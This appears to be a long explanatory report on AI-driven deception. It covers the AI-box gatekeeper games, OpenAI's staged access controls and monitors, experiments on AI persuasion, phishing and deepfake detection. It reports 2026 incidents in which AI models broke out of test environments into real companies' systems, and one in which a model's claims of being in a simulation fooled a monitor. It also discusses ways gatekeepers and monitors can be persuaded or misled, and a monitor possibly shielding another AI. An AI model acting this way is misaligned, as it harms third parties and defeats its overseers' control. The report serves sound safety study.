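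Hotlines are cheap to run, but they only work if the other side answers. China declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, just after the United States had shot down a Chinese balloon. A reply also proves only who sent it, not that it is true. A government that had launched an attack would have good reason to deny it and play for time. A hotline is therefore more useful for checking whether a president really made a statement than for checking whether an attack is under way, which still requires radar.

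Advance notice of missile tests can help with Dumbacher's scenario, in which a test looks like an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to give each other this notice. But it has to reach the right people. In January 1995, Russian radar crews mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile because Norway's warning had not reached them.

Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that a person must be involved in any major military operation, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent said in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. No written statement released after the talks included this promise, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Such a promise guards against a machine launching weapons by itself, but it offers little protection against deception, because a deceived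 president is still a human making the decision.

### Limiting what counts as evidence

Dumbacher would allow only verified and unaltered data into the conference calls where officials discuss an attack. She also wants intelligence agencies to tell policymakers when AI has produced or changed something, as the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, already does in its reports. Shanahan wants staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear decisions.

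Disclosure takes little effort and would make people less likely to trust AI too much, but it covers only AI that the government's own staff know they have used. An enemy will not label a deepfake, and an analyst who believes the video will pass it on without a warning.

A strict verification rule would keep out more fakes, but it would also keep out true information that nobody has had time to verify, some of which could prevent a war. For example, if a satellite detects what looks like an attack while live pictures show the supposed attacker's leaders at a public ceremony with their families, the pictures give officials a reason to doubt the warning. One compromise would be to let officials treat unverified public material as a reason to wait but never as a reason to launch. An enemy preparing a real attack could then fake scenes of normal life to delay the response, but for a country that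 can retaliate later, a delay is less dangerous than launching because of a fake.

A president may see a deepfake before a conference call begins, whatever the rules for the call. An apparently real video of a burning city may be hard to set aside, and Dumbacher thinks policymakers might trust their own eyes and devices over an intelligence assessment. Staff can refuse to cite the video, but they would also have to bring it up themselves early in the call and explain that they have no evidence it is real.

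## The AI-box role-plays: can a gatekeeper be talked into releasing an AI?

Some AI systems run in confinement, with limits on what they can reach or do, such as no internet access. The system would be of little use if nobody could loosen those limits, and a person with the authority to do so is called a gatekeeper. Like a finance director or a president, a gatekeeper depends on what others report, and some of those reports may come from the AI system itself.

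In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, argued that an AI far more intelligent than humans would talk someone into releasing it from confinement. He was disputing the view that it would be enough to keep a highly capable AI on sealed hardware, with a text channel as its only link to the outside world, until its programmers were convinced it was safe. People who disagreed with him said they could always refuse, and couldn't imagine anything that would change their minds.

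No such AI existed, so Yudkowsky offered to play the part. If he could talk a determined person into releasing him, a machine that thought faster and knew more should be able to do it too. A refusal would be weaker evidence that people could resist such a machine, since a better persuader might have succeeded.

### How the game works

Two people, one playing the AI and the other the gatekeeper, talk by text for an agreed minimum time, usually two hours. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out. Otherwise the AI player pays the gatekeeper a small sum, set at $10 in the first game and $20 in the second.

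Yudkowsky wrote the full rules after those two games. The AI player may lie, threaten and manipulate within the story, but may not offer or threaten anything in the real world. The AI player decides the result of any test in the story, so a gatekeeper who asks to inspect the AI's code sees whatever the AI player describes. The gatekeeper must keep talking until the time is up but may resist in any way, including dropping out of character or refusing without giving a reason.

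Neither player may reveal the conversation unless both agree. Yudkowsky did not want readers to see a successful argument and decide that it would not have worked on them, when a different argument might have.

### Who let the AI out

Nathan Russell played the first gatekeeper in March 2002 and David McFadzean the second that July. Both released Yudkowsky. He then played three more games for higher stakes. The first of those gatekeepers let him out, the next two refused, and he stopped playing.

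Other people took up the game. One of the most active, who wrote under the name Tuxedage, lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* describes Tuxedage's later win against a gatekeeper called SoundLogic. The rules had been changed to require the gatekeeper to read and consider each message and to ban web browsing during the game. A reader later asked SoundLogic whether releasing the AI had been the right decision. After some thought, SoundLogic said no, and described having been in a phase of wanting to let the AI out.

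Tuxedage then lost two games for much more money. Each gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have paid $750 in total if they had released the AI. The game against Alexei lasted two and a half hours. Alexei had insisted on deciding the facts of the imaginary world, which removed some of the AI player's usual power, but still reported nearly losing a couple of times. The other gatekeeper, who was anonymous, held out for five hours, partly by deceiving the AI player. Tuxedage later won two more games, for a record of three wins and three losses, apparently counting only games played as the AI.

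*I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* is a much later account by a gatekeeper called Datawitch, who had thought it impossible to lose to someone of roughly equal ability. The AI player, Ra, lived in the same home and knew Datawitch well. They typed to each other from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake, before Datawitch gave in.

### What the games can show

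Several people who were sure they would refuse to release the AI ended up releasing it. This is enough to discredit the reasoning "I can't think of an argument that would persuade me, so there isn't one." Alexei reached the same conclusion after winning.

AI players were overconfident too. Before their games, Alexei put Tuxedage's chance of winning at 2% and the anonymous gatekeeper put it below 1%, while Tuxedage put it at 90% and 85% respectively. If Tuxedage's figures had been right, the chance of losing both games would have been about 1.5% (0.10 × 0.15). Both gatekeepers said afterwards that Tuxedage would beat the average person most of the time, but each had just seen one impressive performance and had no average person to compare themselves with.

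The results can't show how often the AI would win against members of the public, let alone trained staff. Yudkowsky played only with people who favoured confinement and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. Later players volunteered, often out of curiosity about how anyone could lose. Gatekeepers who win easily may see little reason to write about it, as one pointed out in reply to Datawitch. If 100 games produced 5 releases, and players published all 5 but only 5 of the 95 refusals, readers would see a success rate of 50% instead of 5%.

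Secrecy makes the releases hard to interpret. Without a transcript, outsiders can't rule out a bribe, or a gatekeeper who gave in to help warn the world about AI. An AI player might argue that a refusal would make people complacent about real AI. Players disagree about whether this appeal breaks the rule against real-world inducements, as the discussion *Here's my theory on this particular AI-Box experiment* shows. A release won this way would reveal little about real confinement, because a real gatekeeper would be releasing a dangerous AI, not losing a game to warn people about one. Some of Tuxedage's games are partly reassuring because other people read the logs and confirmed that the players had followed the rules. A reader of Datawitch's account proposed a similar check, in which a trusted third party would report only whether bribery or a wish to spread the message explained the release.

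The stakes in a role-play also differ from those of a real release, because the gatekeeper knows that no dangerous AI will escape. The gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky in a higher-stakes game later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He doubted that Yudkowsky could win against anyone with a meaningful reason outside the game to refuse, such as money or status. Yudkowsky's two later losses fit that view, though two games are weak evidence.

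Two of Datawitch's readers backed the same view by offering to play gatekeeper and risk at least $10,000 against the AI player's $1,000. That bet would be profitable on average for an AI player with a better than 1 in 11 chance of winning. The first of the two readers predicted that nobody would accept.

Datawitch replied that the game also makes the gatekeeper's job easier than it would be in reality. The AI player is only human and has a few hours, whereas someone guarding a real system might talk to it all day as a job. A small daily chance of release can then add up to a large one over time. If a gatekeeper had a 1 in 200 chance of giving in on each shift (an invented number), the chance of at least one release over 200 shifts would be about 63%. This assumes that every shift carries the same independent risk. If some people almost never give in and others do so quickly, the risk depends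 mostly on who gets the job.

The argument is strongest if nobody can undo a release. SoundLogic's change of mind would have come too late if the AI had already copied itself elsewhere, but a gatekeeper's brief lapse would do less harm if the company could still switch the system off. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", and they justify only refusing to rely on one person's confidence in their own willpower.

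### Tricks don't count, and colleagues can't help

Yudkowsky designed the game to test a claim about persuasion, so the gatekeeper has to want to release the AI, and typing the winning phrase by mistake does not count. This rule excludes nearly everything that made the payment frauds work. A real AI system might fake a message from the head of safety saying that colleagues had already approved more access. The gatekeeper would then open the box believing they were following the rules, without being persuaded that the AI deserved its freedom.

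Under the same rule, an AI that gets most of what it wants without a formal release still loses. In one later game, the AI player lost after two hours and 20 minutes, even though the gatekeeper had by then given the AI access to the medical databases of 500 American hospitals and live video from people's phones, and had let its nanobots into the atmosphere. Yudkowsky did suggest a variant of his rules in which an AI could also win by getting the gatekeeper to accept a disguised means of escape, with a third party as judge.

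Another rule bars the gatekeeper from getting help, either by talking to real friends during the game or by making the AI player convince a simulated committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that a week has passed. Yudkowsky ruled out help because the people he was challenging had said that they personally could hold out. But the rule cuts the gatekeeper off from colleagues, as the non-disclosure agreements allegedly did in the New York case.

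In the hospital game, the gatekeeper kept saying that a proposal was against regulations or that someone else had to be consulted. The consultations were fictional, but the AI player found that they made everything take about three times as long. A real organisation could go further by letting the gatekeeper end the conversation, talk to people the AI system has no contact with and require a second person's approval. Yudkowsky suggested games with several gatekeepers but left them for others to run. Such games would show better than more two-person games how an organisation should confine an AI system.

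### Who can loosen the limits at OpenAI

In 2002, people discussing confinement mostly imagined one box and one decision to open it. At OpenAI in 2026, a model gains access in stages, and different people decide at different points. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the process into research, use by employees and release to customers. The company requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and it trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

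Decisions about whether the protections are sufficient may go to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board provides oversight. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the advisory group recommends which safeguards a powerful model needs before deployment, and the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation. Senior executives are therefore the most powerful gatekeepers. A deceived executive could give staff a genuine instruction, as at Fideuram.

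These executives can use test results instead of relying on a conversation with the model. OpenAI abandoned the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests found that it was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised, according to Wall Street Journal reporting quoted in Zvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A model could still mislead executives by behaving better in tests than in use, but it would have to do so across many tests rather than win over one sympathetic listener.

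In the research stage, a central system called Control Room checks whether each job may keep getting output from a model. Every research job in which a model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, an evidence-based argument that the job is safe. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that Control Room can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, and that all requests are refused if Control Room fails. A model can't get an exception from this software through persuasion, though people still have to judge the safety case.

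Ordinary employees also act as gatekeepers. Once a model is in internal use, staff can give it access to the internet, Slack, code and internal systems, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language summary of OpenAI's November statement. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how monitoring software can pause a long-running session and alert the user, who reviews what happened and can let the work continue if the alert was a false alarm.

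This is closer to the AI-box game than a board meeting is. One person decides, probably wants the task finished and may read the model's explanation of its actions. But they can also inspect the actions themselves, whereas a gatekeeper in the game has to accept whatever evidence the AI player provides.

OpenAI uses a stricter default for suspected breaches of critical security limits during research. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that an alert goes to the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Urgency usually helped the fraudsters, because their targets paid before checking. Under OpenAI's rule, a team that runs out of time is expected to pause the activity, so delay and confusion work against a deceiver.

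### The 2026 incidents

The AI models that got out of test environments in 2026 did so without persuading a gatekeeper. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each case the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

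Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers the first three, which the company found after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, an internal research model broke into a third company's application but stopped after identifying the target as real.

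The fourth incident, from January, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*, the model had accidentally made its assigned target unreachable and tried eight times to end the task, but another fault kept the session open. It then broke into an outside system. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases as serious as these four.

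Anthropic found no sign that the models had tried to evade oversight or pursue goals beyond their assigned tasks. In the runs it studied closely, no human took part in the conversation, so the models had nobody to persuade. These runs show that confinement can fail without persuasion, but they aren't evidence that a human gatekeeper would resist it.

OpenAI's incidents also began with technical weaknesses. In July, its models used a previously unknown software flaw to leave an isolated test environment and then reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, a model in training got limited internet access through a network misconfiguration. Monitoring software flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions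 during training*. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

An AI system may not need to persuade its users to give it internet access, because some already want it to have it. Britain's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a cybersecurity test, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions online, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

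Anthropic later tested whether monitoring software that reads a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents, and one result bears on persuasion. The software would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed.

Anthropic's staff had also relied too much on those statements. In July they described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models' behaviour, partly because the models had written that the systems were simulated. By September they had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, and the model had mostly continued its attack, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning had been biased towards finishing the task, and that the company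 should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's account alone.

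## Experiments on how well AI persuades and misleads people

In the AI-box games, a human played the AI, and the players volunteered because the question interested them. Researchers have since run large experiments in which real AI models try to change people's minds. They randomly assign participants to talk to an AI model, talk to a human persuader or join a comparison group, so differences between the groups are unlikely to come from who is in them. Most participants are paid online volunteers with very little to lose.

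### AI against debaters and canvassers

The strongest evidence that AI can out-argue skilled people comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study from the University of Oxford and the British government's AI Security Institute. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a partner who argued for it, then rated their agreement again. They did not know whether the partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

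The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard, since the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics themselves and did about eight hours of paid research. The AI models still beat them, along with every other group:

| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
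|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5 to 5.7) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, which are ranges of values that fit the data reasonably well. The AI models shifted opinion by about 13 points, enough to move someone from 40 (mildly against) to 53 (mildly in favour). Among participants who started out opposed, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up in support, compared with 24% to 34% in the human groups.

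Coaching helped the returning debaters little, if at all. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations, but they improved by only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5.

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a typed conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence (1.5 to 11.6) over the control group, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence (16.6 to 26.0). Typing may not suit canvassers, who work by talking, so the gap might be smaller in a spoken conversation.

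When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and neither was any effect on a new donation. The fading matters a great deal to a political campaign but hardly at all to a fraudster, who needs the target to stay convinced only until the money has gone, which took a few hours at Fideuram.

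### What happened when the AI had to write at human speed

An ordinary AI model in these experiments answered almost instantly and wrote 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore tested a restricted version of the AI that waited about as long as a debater and wrote messages of about 55 words. The restricted AI no longer had a lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (−1.7 to 1.6), and it did 4.2 points worse than the unrestricted AI.

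The AI seems to have been more persuasive mainly because it could write more in the time available, not because it said better things in each sentence. The researchers think the number of factual claims made the difference. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

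The evidence on how the number of claims affects persuasion is weaker than the evidence on speed and length, because the number of claims wasn't randomly assigned. The restriction also changed speed and length together, so their effects can't be separated. A long reply that arrives instantly might persuade partly because the reader has no time to think of an objection.

False claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones, and participants who heard a larger share of false claims were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied. They could hardly have checked the claims, since verifying 37 of them at two minutes each would take over an hour, about five times as long as the conversation.

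An organisation could deliberately impose a similar restriction. For example, it could limit an AI system's request for wider access to one short page, which reviewers read later with time to check each claim. The system could still do harm, because the restricted AI changed opinions about as much as a coached champion debater.

### Steering people to wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz to test whether AI can get people to act on something false, which is hard to show with policy questions because they often have no correct answer. Each of 888 quiz takers answered ten questions with two possible answers and earned money for getting them right. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human, who argued for an assigned answer. Chance decided whether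 that answer was right or wrong for each question, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose it. The quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 45.7% of the time when Claude argued for it and 35.4% of the time when a human did, a difference of 10.3 points (5.9 to 14.8). People would have made some of these mistakes anyway, since those working alone got about 30% of the questions wrong. Claude therefore reduced the number of correct answers by about 15 in every 100, and the human persuaders reduced it by about 8. Claude was also slightly better than humans at steering people to the right answer, by 3.5 points (0.8 to 6.1).

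The researchers repeated the quiz with another model, DeepSeek v3, and compared it with the human persuaders from the first experiment. DeepSeek was better than the humans at misleading people but had no clear advantage overall.

Claude's advantage over the human persuaders shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by roughly a point per question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The humans were as effective at the end as at the beginning. Most of Claude's decline came on questions where it argued for the wrong answer, and its decline on the other questions was small enough to be chance.

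The most likely explanation is that people noticed Claude was unreliable and began to discount its advice. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where a quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. Afterwards, people followed Claude 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Part of that drop could have arisen because sceptical people are more likely both to reject a wrong answer and to ignore later advice. But sceptics should have produced a similar drop with human persuaders, and that figure hardly changed (60.0% to 59.1%).

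Claude's style may have made its bad advice easier to recognise. Its messages were about five times as long as the human persuaders' and repeated the same rhetorical patterns more often. The researchers did not plan these analyses in advance, so this explanation needs a separate test.

They also linked Claude's success to its use of words such as "absolutely" and "completely". But the newer models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested used fewer such words than humans did and were still more persuasive, so a moderate tone is no reason to trust an AI's argument.

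The quiz gave people an unusually good chance to protect themselves, because about half of the advice was wrong. By contrast, if a finance director's AI assistant were right every day for a year and then gave false information about one large payment, the director would have no earlier lie to learn from.

### Google DeepMind's tests for manipulation

In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added "harmful manipulation" to the risks in its safety framework. The company's definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Version 3.1 of the framework also lists the risk under misuse. The category therefore mainly concerns people using a model to manipulate others, rather than a model manipulating the staff who oversee it.

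*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes Google's experiments on Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The paper defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example through false urgency. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds or a choice between two health supplements. The control group read cards that favoured one side, while the others chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of promoting one side. The researchers told Gemini to use manipulative tactics in one version of the experiment, and in the other gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone.

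The effect was largest for investments. Among participants who had first preferred the other fund, 65% switched after talking to the version instructed to manipulate and 62% after talking to the version given only a goal, compared with 35% of those who read the cards. The odds of switching were 3.4 times (2.6 to 4.5) and 3.1 times (2.3 to 4.0) those of the card readers. For supplements, the version given only a goal was no better than the cards, and worse by one measure. Gemini's safety training on health topics may have made it less engaging, and the cards, which included invented customer reviews, were unusually persuasive.

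Telling Gemini to manipulate people changed its language much more than it changed their decisions. In the policy conversations, manipulative tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8% when they did not, but the two versions were about equally persuasive. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views. This fits the finding that AI persuades mainly by supplying information, and it means a model can strongly influence people without sounding manipulative. The percentages are uncertain because another AI model counted the tactics, and it agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of difficult examples.

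The experiments did not include an honest AI model with no side to promote. Some of the effect may come from talking a decision through with anyone, since participants can get their questions answered in a conversation but not by a card. Google DeepMind (2026) uses these evaluations as a basis for testing its models, so adding a comparison with a neutral assistant would be valuable.

### Phishing emails and automated phone calls

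Some trials test people in situations closer to real fraud, measuring whether they click a link or give away information. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked a link. With a group this small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 18%.

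The volunteers had agreed to take part in a study about emails and received up to three within a few days, which may have made them more careful than usual. Clicking is also only the first step towards losing money. The trial did not compare AI-written emails with ones written by people, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work but not that it works better.

*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) does make that comparison, though it measures only judgement. Its 70 participants found AI-written phishing emails less suspicious than examples from real attacks and, on average, less suspicious than even the harmless emails in the same set. Advice to look for emails that seem odd is of little use if phishing emails seem more normal than harmless ones.

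The best trial using phone calls is already old. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues (2024) had 240 volunteers play employees of an invented company and take calls from an AI system with a stock voice. The system obtained sensitive information from 52% of them. Warning volunteers beforehand lowered the share who gave the information away, from 77% with no warning to 33% with the strongest warning.

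Real employees might be more careful, since the secrets in the trial were invented and revealing them hurt nobody. But real employees don't usually get a warning just before a fraudulent call. The system also relied on 2024 technology, so a current one might do better. The trial had no human callers for comparison, but it shows that a fraudster no longer needs a person to make every call.

### Can a second AI warn people in time?

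A warning given during a conversation can address what is happening in it. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) tested such warnings using a "warden", a second AI model that reads the conversation and can send the user private advice but can't block or change anything. Each of 120 participants made four decisions with help from AI assistants, two of which were honest and two of which had a hidden goal.

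Participants made the decision the dishonest assistant was steering them toward in 65.4% of cases without a warden and 30.4% with one. The decision most like a gatekeeper's was whether to let a coding assistant read and change everything in the user's home folder. For that decision, the warden cut the dishonest assistant's success rate by 39 percentage points. The reductions were similar for an investment (45 points) and a business strategy (38 points). The reduction for a hiring decision was 19 points, which could have been due to chance.

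The warden was an older, weaker model than the assistant it monitored. This is encouraging because an organisation may have to supervise a new model with an older one that it has more reason to trust.

The warden also made people too suspicious of honest assistants, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring decision, it often wrongly flagged ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses as manipulation. The harm was less clear for file access, where users who grew wary usually offered a narrower permission, such as sharing one file, instead of refusing to help. A careful administrator might prefer the narrower permission.

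Whether a warden is worth using depends on how common manipulation is. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is manipulative and that the experiment's figures hold. Over 1,000 conversations, a warden would spoil about 86 good decisions and have roughly a one in three chance of preventing the single bad one. That would not be worthwhile for everyday office work, but it could be for a decision to give an AI system lasting access to a bank's payments, where a false warning may waste an afternoon and missed manipulation may cost millions.

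The experiment doesn't show how much the warden's advice mattered, because the warden's presence alone may have made people more careful. In simulations with AI models in place of the users, a simple instruction to be sceptical worked about as well as some wardens, but not as well as the best ones. If the same is true of people, a standing reminder could provide part of the protection without a second AI.

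A dishonest assistant might also deceive the warden. In the experiment, the assistant's goal was only to influence the user, but Anthropic found with Mythos 5 that a model's own statements can also mislead a monitor. In Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026), Dawn Song, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raises the possibility that a monitor might fail to report a problem because it is protecting another AI.

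### From paid volunteers to trained officials

None of these experiments involved a trained official facing an irreversible decision. There are good arguments on both sides about how far the results apply to that situation.

One reason to expect similar effects is that knowledge gave only limited protection. In the British policy experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less. High stakes don't reliably make people careful either. Fideuram's chairman and Massimo Moratti had far more to lose than a £1 bonus, and both acted without checking independently. An AI system that someone works with daily also has more chances to persuade them than it would in one 14-minute chat.

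The main argument against generalizing from these experiments is that people risk nothing by changing their minds in a survey. In Akbulut and colleagues' experiments, Gemini had much less effect on what people did with their money than on their opinions. With the manipulative version, 62% of people put some of a small bonus into their chosen investment, compared with 52% with the cards. For donations to a campaign group, the shares were 15% and 12%, a difference that could be chance. The Save the Children experiment found a larger effect, but many people are glad to give a little to a good cause. Someone asked to release a dangerous AI system or send €95 million abroad has reasons to refuse that the volunteers didn't have.

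The volunteers also decided alone, like the gatekeepers in the AI-box games. Officials usually have colleagues who can step in, as the secretaries did when people phoned on behalf of the fake Italian defence minister.

The experiments seem more worrying for decisions that one person can make alone after a conversation than for decisions that already depend on outside evidence. A president who hears a brilliant argument that missiles are on their way still has officers who can check the radar. But many of the decisions people can make alone don't feel important at the time. An OpenAI employee deciding whether to let a paused AI session continue, for example, may think as little is at stake as a volunteer in an online study does.

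The number of targets matters too. Suppose training and procedures cut an attacker's success rate from 30% to 1%. That would protect any one finance employee well, but an attacker who could automatically contact 1,000 of them would still succeed about ten times.

A more informative trial would put finance staff or duty officers in a realistic exercise with their usual colleagues, rules and workload. An AI model or a skilled person would then try to persuade them to skip a required check, and the researchers would count how many did.

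## Can people or software spot the fake?

Someone who answers a suspicious call can judge whether the voice sounds like the person the caller claims to be, and whether it sounds artificial. A cloned voice can be recognisably the boss's but slightly robotic, or perfectly natural but more like somebody else's. *Single and Multi-Speaker Cloned Voice Detection* (2023) explains that engineers rate cloned voices on these two qualities separately. Experiments on listeners give different results for each.

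### How well people do

*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) combined the results of 56 papers with 86,155 participants. On average, people were right 55.5% of the time (confidence interval 48.9% to 62.1%), when guessing would give about 50%. Average accuracy was 62.1% for audio, 57.3% for video and 53.2% for still images, but none of these averages was clearly above chance. People may still be better than chance at spotting fake voices, because the audio average is based on only eight results and has a wide confidence interval (38% to 83%). Accuracy also depends heavily on how good the fakes in each experiment were.

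Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2024), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested listeners on clones of 220 speakers, made with a commercial service. In one experiment, 304 people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. They didn't know that some of the voices were AI-made. The median listener answered "same" for all pairs of real clips from one speaker, 83% of pairs of a real clip and a clone of the same speaker, and 11% of pairs from two different people with similar voices.

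Another 300 people heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real voices. These listeners were concentrating on spotting fakes, which an accountant at work would not be.

The newest large experiment, *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), had 1,290 listeners compare recordings of 100 public figures. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording of its source to be the same person in 59% of responses, compared with 69% for two different real recordings of one person. Listeners expect some difference because voices vary from day to day and from one microphone to another. An employee who hung up whenever a voice sounded slightly off would therefore hang up on many real colleagues.

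The listener couldn't name the speaker in nearly four-fifths of these trials. People generally do better with voices they know, but they can still be fooled. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants heard a clone of the voice of a university professor they knew, and recognised the clone correctly in 37% of cases.

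Good clones also make people doubt real voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) mixed 40 real recordings with 40 clones. Listeners called 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices human, a difference small enough to be chance. A second group heard the same real recordings among generic AI voices, which imitated nobody and were easier to spot, and called 81% of the real recordings human. Lavan and colleagues had removed breaths and other noises from every clip, which took away some of the clues a phone call might offer.

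A fraudulent script doesn't seem to make an artificial voice easier to notice. In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) played 22 people the openings of invented scam calls, half read by humans and half by AI. The listeners were right 37.5% of the time and often fairly confident when wrong. The study had few listeners and only two AI voices and two human speakers, so the result may reflect those four voices more than listeners in general.

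Fake videos used to be easier to spot. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed five-second silent clips to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers spotted 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two earlier collections, which consist largely of swapped and animated faces. They spotted only 52.6% of the clips that seven recent AI models had generated from scratch, although they recognised real videos about equally well in all three collections.

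The volunteers marked 25.2% of the fakes from one of the seven models as fake. They marked 24.0% of the real videos as fake too, so they apparently couldn't tell the two apart. A video call lasts longer than these clips and, unlike them, has sound, which gives the other person more evidence to judge by.

### Does training help?

Training helps a little, at least in the short run. Accuracy averaged 65.1% in the experiments that Diel and colleagues found on improving detection, but that figure mixes training with other kinds of help, such as advice from AI and fakes with deliberately exaggerated flaws. For faces, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, put the figure at 62.2% and urged caution about its practical value.

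Just playing people examples of fake speech barely helps them spot it. In *Warning*, a 2023 experiment by Kimberly Mai and colleagues, it raised listeners' score from 73.8 to 75.5, where guessing would score 50 and perfect detection 100.

Lessons about particular flaws also go out of date. CBS News reported that extra fingers are disappearing from AI pictures. Veriff, a company that sells identity checks, found that people now look for odd skin, hair or teeth, but AI software increasingly gets these features right.

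Barrington and colleagues' advice to keep the caller talking and ask open-ended questions may stay useful for longer. Listeners judged clips more accurately when they were longer or unscripted. In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted clips and 77% for unscripted ones, though that difference could have been chance. Software generated the cloned voices in these experiments from written text. With live voice conversion, a real person supplies the hesitations and rhythm, so a long conversation may reveal less.

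### What detectors look for

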